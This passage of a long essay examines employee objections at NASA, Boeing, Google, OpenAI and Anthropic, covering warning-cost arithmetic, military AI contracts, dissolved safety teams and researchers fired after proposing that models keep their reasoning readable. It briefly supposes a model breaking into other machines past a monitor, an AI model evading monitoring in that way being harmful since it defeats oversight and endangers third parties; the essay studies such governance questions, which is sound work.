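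The Boeing case also fits Vaughan's theory less well than the shuttle disasters do. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the main factors, along with production pressures. People who hide a problem from a regulator usually don't regard it as normal. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, so it is not neutral, but they drew on about two dozen interviews and 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

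### The warnings that no accident followed

On the morning Challenger launched, a second contractor, Rockwell, warned NASA that ice on the launch tower might break loose and hit the shuttle's orbiter, which Rockwell had built. One of its vice-presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers calculated that the ice would miss, and managers went ahead. The Rogers Commission found that ice played no part in the accident.

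If the seals had held, no commission would have examined either warning. Commissions also examine warnings already knowing the outcome. Vaughan found that signs of danger which seemed obvious after the disaster had looked weak, mixed or routine to the engineers at the time.

In this case the commission avoided hindsight. It called the decision to launch with so much ice questionable, even though the ice did no harm, because NASA again seemed to require proof that launching was unsafe when it should have required proof that it was safe. The commission also found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and had never clearly told NASA not to launch.

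To judge whether managers should heed warnings in general, we need to count the false ones too. Suppose stopping costs 1 unit and ignoring a true warning costs 200. If a warning has probability *p* of being true, ignoring it costs 200*p* on average, so stopping pays whenever

*p* > 1/200, or 0.5%.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true, and investigates them before acting. The investigators flag 18 of the 20 true warnings but also 98 false ones.

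| Response | Times the company stops | True warnings it ignores | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed every warning | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Investigate, then stop for those that look serious | 116 | 2 | 516 |

Heeding every warning leads to a quarter of the losses that ignoring every warning does, even though 98% of the warnings are false. An objector can therefore be right to ask for a delay even when she is probably wrong about the danger. Investigating each warning first reduces losses further, as long as the investigation itself adds less than about half a unit of loss per warning.

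These results depend on how much each stop costs. If each stop costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 5%, and heeding every warning would cost 10,000 units, compared with 4,000 for ignoring them all. A manager with good reason to think a delay is very expensive may reasonably reject most warnings.

Suppose a company's engineers give 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are correct. If the company ignores them all, it will have 20 accidents. Each inquiry will find that somebody gave a correct warning and a manager overruled it. A person who read all 20 reports might conclude that such warnings are always right, although only one in 50 was.

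### Why a manager may still ignore a good bet

The calculation so far counts the consequences for everybody, but a manager deciding about one warning faces different consequences himself. If he stops, he will certainly miss this month's deadline, and everyone will know who caused the delay. If he goes ahead, there will probably be no accident. If there is one, it may come years later, other people will suffer most of the harm, and he will share the blame with everyone else who approved the decision.

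Suppose the manager bears the whole 1-unit loss from stopping, but only 20 units of the 200-unit loss from an accident. If a warning has a 2% chance of being true, he loses 0.4 units on average by ignoring it, so he does better by going ahead. The average loss to everyone together is 4 units, four times the loss from stopping. He would stop for his own sake only if the chance were above 5%, or above 10% if there is an even chance that he'll have changed jobs before any accident.

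A manager who ignores warnings won't necessarily learn from experience. If he ignores 34 warnings that each have a 2% chance of being true, he has about an even chance of never seeing an accident, and he may come to believe he has excellent judgement. If he heeds a warning instead, he may never find out whether he prevented an accident. The managers in Jackall's chemical company put off maintenance for much the same reason.

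People can also exaggerate how disruptive stopping would be. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or later, a delay of a few hours. By the evening its engineers were proposing a minimum temperature, and Mulloy was talking about waiting until April. A permanent rule is much more disruptive than a single delay, so an objector may do better to ask for the delay and propose the rule later.

### When no accident can settle the matter

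Some of these findings apply directly to moral objections. Managers can shift the burden of proof onto any objector, fail to pass an objection on to their superiors, or treat silence at the end of a meeting as agreement. They would also personally lose as much by stopping work on a product whether an employee calls it dangerous or morally wrong.

The arithmetic applies less well to moral objections, because nobody can count how many of 1,000 were true. Tests can show whether an O-ring seals, and tests or later incidents could show whether the engineer at our invented AI developer is right that the monitor misses intrusions. But she also claims that the company shouldn't expose strangers to this danger without their consent. That claim is no weaker if the model never breaks into another machine, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong.

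An executive can still use the 0.5% threshold as a rough guide by treating *p* as her estimate of the probability that the objector is morally right. But she can't check her estimates against past cases, so two honest executives could put *p* at 1% and 60% and never discover which was closer.

Normalisation may also be harder to reverse when the problem is moral. Engineers could at least inspect the O-rings for damage after a flight. Using people's data without asking them, or releasing a model without consulting those it puts at risk, may leave nothing to inspect. The practice becomes more ordinary each time, without an accident to force the company to reconsider the first objection.

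A demand for proof would be even less fair to the engineer than it was to Boisjoly. He might have shown with better data that cold damaged the seals, but she can't run a test to show that consent matters. The company could instead ask whoever wants the release to justify it with a reason the strangers could accept.

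## Objections to military contracts at Google and other AI developers

Accident investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether a warning was right, but staff who object to a military contract often can't, because the customer may keep secret how it used their work. Google's employees have run two large campaigns against such contracts. The company gave up one contract in 2018 and signed another in 2026 despite their protests. Comparing the two campaigns helps show what makes an objection effective, although much else changed in the eight years between them.

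### How Google left Project Maven

Google was the Pentagon's partner in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones as part of the Pentagon's targeting. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract in 2018 and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's leaders at first refused to give way, then chose not to renew the contract.

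Google also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, separately signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed.

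The protest changed what Google did but didn't end the Maven programme. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. The protest succeeded for employees who didn't want to take part themselves, but not for anyone who hoped to keep AI out of targeting.

### Why Google dropped its exclusion of weapons

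Google's staff kept objecting to other military work. TIME reported that in 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. The same year, Google dismissed US employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, first heard of Nimbus because of those dismissals. She later helped organise protests there, so the dismissals may have spread the objection.

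On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said that the world had become much more dangerous, nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and AI companies needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm and that it still respected international law and human rights.

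Hassabis could be right about the danger but wrong that nothing had changed. In 2018 Google had ruled out certain uses, whatever their benefits. Now it had to weigh each use, which it couldn't do if a customer wouldn't disclose the use. Later objectors could also no longer cite a written promise, and some of the responsible-AI advocates described earlier had found such a promise valuable.

### One researcher's attempt to stop the next contract

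Alex Turner, who wrote the essay about leaving, was a research scientist at DeepMind. He began his campaign in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the department. Dean suggested that he email Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, its cloud head Thomas Kurian, and Hassabis. Turner did so and says none of them replied.

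Turner doubted that a mass protest would work. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought it could replace 100 ordinary engineers more easily than one or two of its leading scientists. He therefore concentrated on Dean. In late February the Pentagon was pressing the AI developer Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and Turner expected Google to accept the same terms. He organised a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal, and says about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two.

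Several senior employees also signalled to Turner that they would take a stand if Dean did. This resembles the sealed letter described earlier, except that everything depended on Dean. Turner avoided relying on a larger group because he expected Pichai to break it up by offering some members large bonuses to stay.

Whether it was wise to rely on Dean alone depends on how many departures it would take to make Google give way. Suppose each of five scientists has an 80% chance of holding firm, independently of the others. If Google would give way only when all five held firm, the group would succeed 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. If losing any one of them would be enough, the group would almost always succeed. Relying on Dean alone made sense if his departure would hurt Google about as much as losing all five.

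In March 2026 Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. He quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to some officials' worry that Google might back out of military work again, as it had after the 2018 protest.

Turner also wrote a 25-page document proposing contract wording and an internal review body. He says that over lunch Dean did not take up the idea of leading that body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they left his messages unanswered for days at a time. One referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months. He never received an assessment and concludes that nobody made one, though he concedes that he doesn't know what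 happened and that there may have been a legitimate complication.

Senior managers had meanwhile told him not to worry, because Google's leaders wouldn't sign such a deal. If the managers believed this, they had little reason to hurry the proposal. In this position, an objection seems premature until the deal is signed, and by then it is too late. The Chicago scientists who wrote the Franck Report had a similar problem in 1945.

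On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Turner also signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google signed the contract the same day. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night.

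Other sources support much of the public part of Turner's essay. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) confirms the letter, and the New York Times reported on the petition and the brief. Nolan quotes a post Turner wrote when the deal emerged, in which he said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told her that Google had never clearly informed staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. But the accounts of the unanswered emails, the lunch with Dean and the fate of the proposal come from Turner alone. He acknowledges this and warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations.

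### What Google agreed to, and how it answered its staff

The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, the parties agree that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no right to veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

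Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the wording on surveillance and weapons has no legal force, so the Pentagon wouldn't breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. Both were judging wording that The Information obtained from an unnamed source.

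A Google spokesperson called the contract an extension of an agreement from the previous November, and said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In another statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest*, Google said it was proud to be part of a broad group of companies that support national security. Nolan writes that Google could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's wording would have exposed it to serious legal and business risks.

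A better defence of Google is that an elected government, rather than a company's engineers, should decide how a country fights. This argument is stronger here than when a company overrules its staff about its own product. However, lawmakers haven't settled some of the questions that worry the staff. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Deferring to the government on what is lawful also doesn't oblige a company to sell it the technology.

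Those who signed the letter to Pichai argued that on classified work Google would have neither the knowledge nor the power to stop harmful uses. Google could have answered this argument, but saying that it favours human oversight doesn't do so, because it can't see whether any oversight takes place. The closest thing to a reply that the unnamed researcher could cite was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships, which didn't explicitly mention the agreement. Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged staff to trust its leaders.

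The staff therefore got general reasons but no direct answer to the argument, and nobody told them what evidence would change the decision. Google's leaders may have weighed the argument carefully in private, and they couldn't have disclosed everything about a military negotiation. But they could have explained why they were willing to supply a customer when they couldn't observe how it used the models.

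### A contract that an ethics review may have stopped

Google had turned down other military work only weeks earlier. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had been successful. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, while Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". Turner, who quotes Bloomberg's report, takes the withdrawal as a sign that Google's ethics review can have real power.

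The official reason may be true, or reviewers may have only added to doubts that managers already had. If the review did decide the matter, the outcome differed from that of the April contract because the drone contest had a stated purpose that reviewers could judge. When a contract allows any lawful purpose, reviewers can judge only the customer and the terms, and nobody has to consult them later about a particular use. A company with an effective review process could therefore lose most of its benefit by signing one sufficiently general contract.

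If an ethical objection did end Google's part in the drone contest, the company hid that by giving a different explanation to staff who think objecting is useless.

### Resignations and a union

Turner left Google because of the contract, and OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) lists his resignation in mid-July. TechRadar reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned over it and told colleagues in a letter that management had lost its moral compass. Dean left in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

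According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori joined DeepMind to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. The day after Google announced the contract, she combined sick leave and holiday to take time off, and in October she resigned. Her own project was harmless and she objected to what the company did elsewhere, so moving to another team wouldn't have met her objection.

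She also published her employment contract, which forbids her for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses, and credits Liguori's campaign. Her public exit seems to have won a concession on what staff may say, but none on military work.

Other employees have tried to gain a formal say. On 5 May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Computer Weekly reports that 98% of voters backed the move, but only Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind took part, so the figure doesn't show what all staff wanted. The organisers' demands included an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the old promise on weapons, an independent ethics body, and an individual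 right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google declined on 20 May to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, quotes a union official complaining that management had treated the staff's concerns as a box-ticking exercise. A spokesperson said Google DeepMind had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon.

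Even if the unions win a ballot, Google may not have to discuss its contracts with them. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind makes the same argument. A right to refuse a project seems closer to a working condition than a ban on military sales does, so it may be easier to win. It would let someone like Liguori refuse to build a weapon, but others could still build it.

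Union members could also strike. Steinhorn's interviewees believe DeepMind would struggle to replace them, and staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would refuse work that significantly improves Google's main products. Liguori now thinks they should have stopped work in 2026 instead of relying on petitions.

### When leaders or customers object

At Anthropic, the chief executive and his colleagues themselves objected. The company's existing Pentagon contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in February 2026 it refused to remove those limits. The government then told all its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and Turner reports that a judge later called the label "classic illegal First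 Amendment retaliation".

Nobody at Anthropic had to persuade a reluctant boss or wait for a policy team. The company kept its own models out of uses it considered wrong, at considerable cost, much as Google had done with Maven. But the Pentagon could still turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and by May seven companies, including Google, had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

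Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms too, and that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. He argues that a refusal by Google would still have mattered, because refusals by two large companies might have encouraged others to resist. This is plausible, but nobody can test it now.

OpenAI's staff and customers got further than Google's. Nolan reports that the agreement caused dissent among employees, a boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The company also says it kept full control of its safety filters, which Google did not.

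The staff and customers protested at the same time, so it's hard to say which group influenced Altman. The timing probably helped too. The unnamed DeepMind researcher thought Google was hoping people had moved on after the uproar over OpenAI.

### What had changed since 2018

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Analysing drone footage | Any lawful government purpose |
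| Signatures | About 4,000 | Over 600, later about 1,000 |
| Google's written policy | Exclusion of weapons adopted after the protest | Exclusion removed 14 months earlier |
| Other suppliers | Google was the Pentagon's partner | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| What Google had to do to satisfy the protesters | Let a contract lapse | Refuse a customer that had just punished another company |
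| Result | Google left | Google signed |

The contract's price does little to explain why Google accepted it. In 2018 Google gave up a bid for a contract worth $10 billion, while Common Dreams values the 2026 agreement at $200 million. But refusing could have put much more than the contract at risk. Turner points out that Google held many other government contracts and faced legal action over its monopolies.

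Government pressure better explains the timing, because Google signed about two months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic. But Google had dropped its rule against weapons work a year before that dispute, so its leaders were already willing to consider such work. Anthropic also refused under heavier pressure, so the pressure didn't make refusal impossible.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees since then, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. She may well be right about most of Google's staff, but less so about leading AI researchers, who still have excellent alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that John Jumper and two other veterans of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, recently left for Anthropic. The people with the most power to object could also leave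 most easily, a combination that worried Hirschman.

Laura Nolan says that after the Maven protest, Google's managers shut down many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The unnamed researcher said that some colleagues didn't know about the letter to Pichai. The fall from 4,000 signatures to about 1,000 therefore doesn't show that fewer people objected. Granovetter's model implies that people who object may never sign if they can't see that others have.

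These explanations are hard to separate with only two episodes at one company. The evidence best fits the view that Google's leaders already wanted military work, and that the government gave them another reason to accept it by making refusal dangerous. They also had less to fear from their staff, who were less organised than before. If the government stopped threatening companies that refuse and Google still sought no binding limits, its leaders' own views would look more important than the pressure. If Google instead asked for the limits that Anthropic had demanded, the pressure would look like the main cause.

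## Safety objections at OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's employees objected to what a customer might do with their work, whereas the best-known objections at OpenAI and Anthropic concern the companies' main product. Some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Changing jobs wouldn't protect them from that danger, which makes Hirschman's choice between voice and exit particularly hard.

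### Leaving to found a competitor

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and formed the company in 2021, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded developer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and try your own.

Founding a competitor can achieve more than an ordinary resignation, because the new company can show that a precaution is affordable. But when employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI lost people who would probably have pressed later objections, and it gained another competitor. Anthropic employees now cite competition as a reason their own company keeps building models they consider dangerous.

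### When nearly all of OpenAI's staff objected

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped dismiss Altman, signed it too. Altman returned within a week, and most of the board left.

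OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff could make the decision impossible to carry out. Acting together was unusually easy for them because so many signed the letter that nobody stood out, and everyone had another job waiting. Many also had a financial reason to sign, since their OpenAI shares would have lost value if the company had collapsed. By contrast, employees who refused to work on a dangerous release would usually be putting their own money at risk.

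The letter was also not clearly a moral objection. The board had said little about its reasons, so a careful employee could think it had acted badly without taking any view on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, agreed that the board should have resigned. But he disliked details of the letter, including its failure to ask for an independent new board, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. So not signing didn't necessarily mean supporting the board.

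The episode also weakened a safeguard, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be able to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Afterwards, any director who wanted to stop a release for safety reasons had to consider whether the staff would revolt.

### The end of the superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

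Leike explained his resignation on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

By Leike's account, OpenAI had agreed that his research was worth doing but hadn't given his team the resources it needed. Monthly figures for the computing power the team received would have helped more than protection from retaliation, which would not have addressed the shortage. The company had promised a specific amount, so anyone could have checked the figures against it.

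OpenAI launched its model GPT-4 Omni the same month. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that leaders went ahead despite employees' concerns about the time frame and sped through safety tests. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be accurate if staff completed every required test but had less time to follow up odd results.

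A launch can go ahead without a required approval. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, describe an example in a letter to Altman. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied that the test had happened, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

### Shares in exchange for silence

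Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would, and it released former staff from the promise.

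A company can silence people with a threat it never carries out. Suppose a former employee holds shares worth $1 million and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them if she publishes a critical essay. Her expected loss from publishing is $100,000, and the essay probably won't change what the company does. The agreement also forbade people to mention it, so recruits couldn't easily learn about it before they joined.

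Publicity rather than private complaints seems to have ended the practice, since OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the Vox article. Other restrictions may have remained. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that the company used illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that he feared such agreements were stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators. In questions published by Schatz's office, other senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict policies against retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

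In June 2024, current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", asking AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). The letter covered how staff could speak, not whether a particular model was safe, so people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still sign it.

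### Objections to lawful products

Some objections at OpenAI had little to do with catastrophe. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked there for two years, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that information. She didn't claim that advertising was always wrong. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers.

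That reply addresses what OpenAI intended at the time, but Hitzig was worried about how the company's incentives would change it later. Neither side could settle this with evidence from the first month of advertising. A misconduct hotline would probably turn away a moral objection like Hitzig's, because no rule forbade the product.

The case of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president for product policy, is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the allegation false.

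Someone can object to a product and also mistreat a colleague, so her objection doesn't prove that OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was a pretext. An independent investigator could check whether OpenAI had kept employees who faced similar accusations from colleagues but had never opposed a product. If it had, retaliation would be much more likely.

### A promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

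Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not necessarily pause if competitors were close behind. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

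As the formal models showed, this argument can be right, but several developers can use it at once. The change also made it harder for objectors inside Anthropic to argue their case. Under the old policy, an employee could say that the company had promised to stop. Under the new one, she would also have to argue about how far ahead of other developers the company was, which a safety researcher may be unable to know.

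### Colleagues who agreed with a resignation and stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned in a series of posts, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." ABC7 reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply understood what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly as they would. If he is right, telling staff more about the danger could help at OpenAI but would change little at Anthropic.

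Two senior researchers publicly supported part of what Coxon said while remaining at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that developers kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither researcher said in these statements that Anthropic should stop, so the statements support Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs more than his verdict on the company.

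Such statements may make it easier for others to speak up. In Milgram's experiments, people refused far more often after watching a peer refuse without suffering for it. But Anthropic's employees saw colleagues talk about the danger without refusing to work on a model, so they learned only that talking was safe.

Staying can be reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is this large. If a researcher's work lowers the chance of extinction by just a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves about 800,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But he can't measure such a small effect, and if his reputation also helps the company recruit engineers and move faster, he might raise the risk by as much as he lowers it. The same calculation could justify staying whether the danger was 10% or 50%, so it doesn't set a level of risk at which he should leave.

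When staff speak for themselves, others can also mistake their views for the company's. Financial Express later reported the 10% figure as a warning from Anthropic, although it was Hubinger's personal estimate.

### Three researchers whom OpenAI fired

At OpenAI, three researchers who had spoken just as openly soon lost their jobs. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator thezvi, collects some of their earlier posts. Mikita Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang had warned about the speed of development.

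They had also objected to designing models to reason in a form nobody could read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets people check what a model is planning, but some AI researchers were discussing designs that would make less of this reasoning readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that by August 2026 Balesni and colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models with such designs. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. By his account, OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, and he removed company secrets before sharing it.

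On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt. A week later the company called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

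The two sides disagree about the reason.

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that was investigating the Hugging Face attack | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
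| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it at once |

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the violations went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said using the messaging app Signal was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. The three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

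All three researchers were outspoken about safety, but this is weaker evidence that OpenAI treated them unfairly than it may seem. The company was looking for people who had talked to an outside safety researcher, and people who work on safety and care about it are the most likely to have done so. Even a fair investigation would mostly have found people like them. The lack of written reasons is stronger evidence of unfair treatment, because the researchers couldn't answer an accusation that nobody had spelled out to them. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing the details, but those wouldn't prevent it from telling the researchers themselves.

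The rules may also have been unclear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. OpenAI calls the same policies clear. It could settle much of this disagreement by publishing its rules for contact with outside investigators as they stood in August.

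Their letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside evaluators access, keep its models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with all three recommendations. OpenAI could accept these recommendations and still discourage anyone else from asking for the same things. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

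That fear doesn't depend on why OpenAI really fired them, because an employee who can't tell whether the company punished a leak or an objection will want to avoid both. Aschenbrenner's case probably made the fear worse. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless document with three outside researchers, and he claims OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

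### Rules or culture

Two days after the firings, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent more than three years at the company, helped draft its main safety policy, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He argued that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws.

Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening its safeguards. He thought this method would become more dangerous as models improved, because one failure could be a disaster. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several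 layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's account resembles Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster, in which conscientious people caused deaths by following ordinary practice. But NASA also had elaborate reviews and several layers of protection, and Boeing worked in one of the most closely regulated industries. The industries Robinson holds up as examples also depend on rules more than he suggests, since nuclear operators and airlines plan carefully partly because regulators can shut them down. If OpenAI's staff had to prove that a model was safe before each launch, their habits would probably change too.

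### Who joins and who leaves

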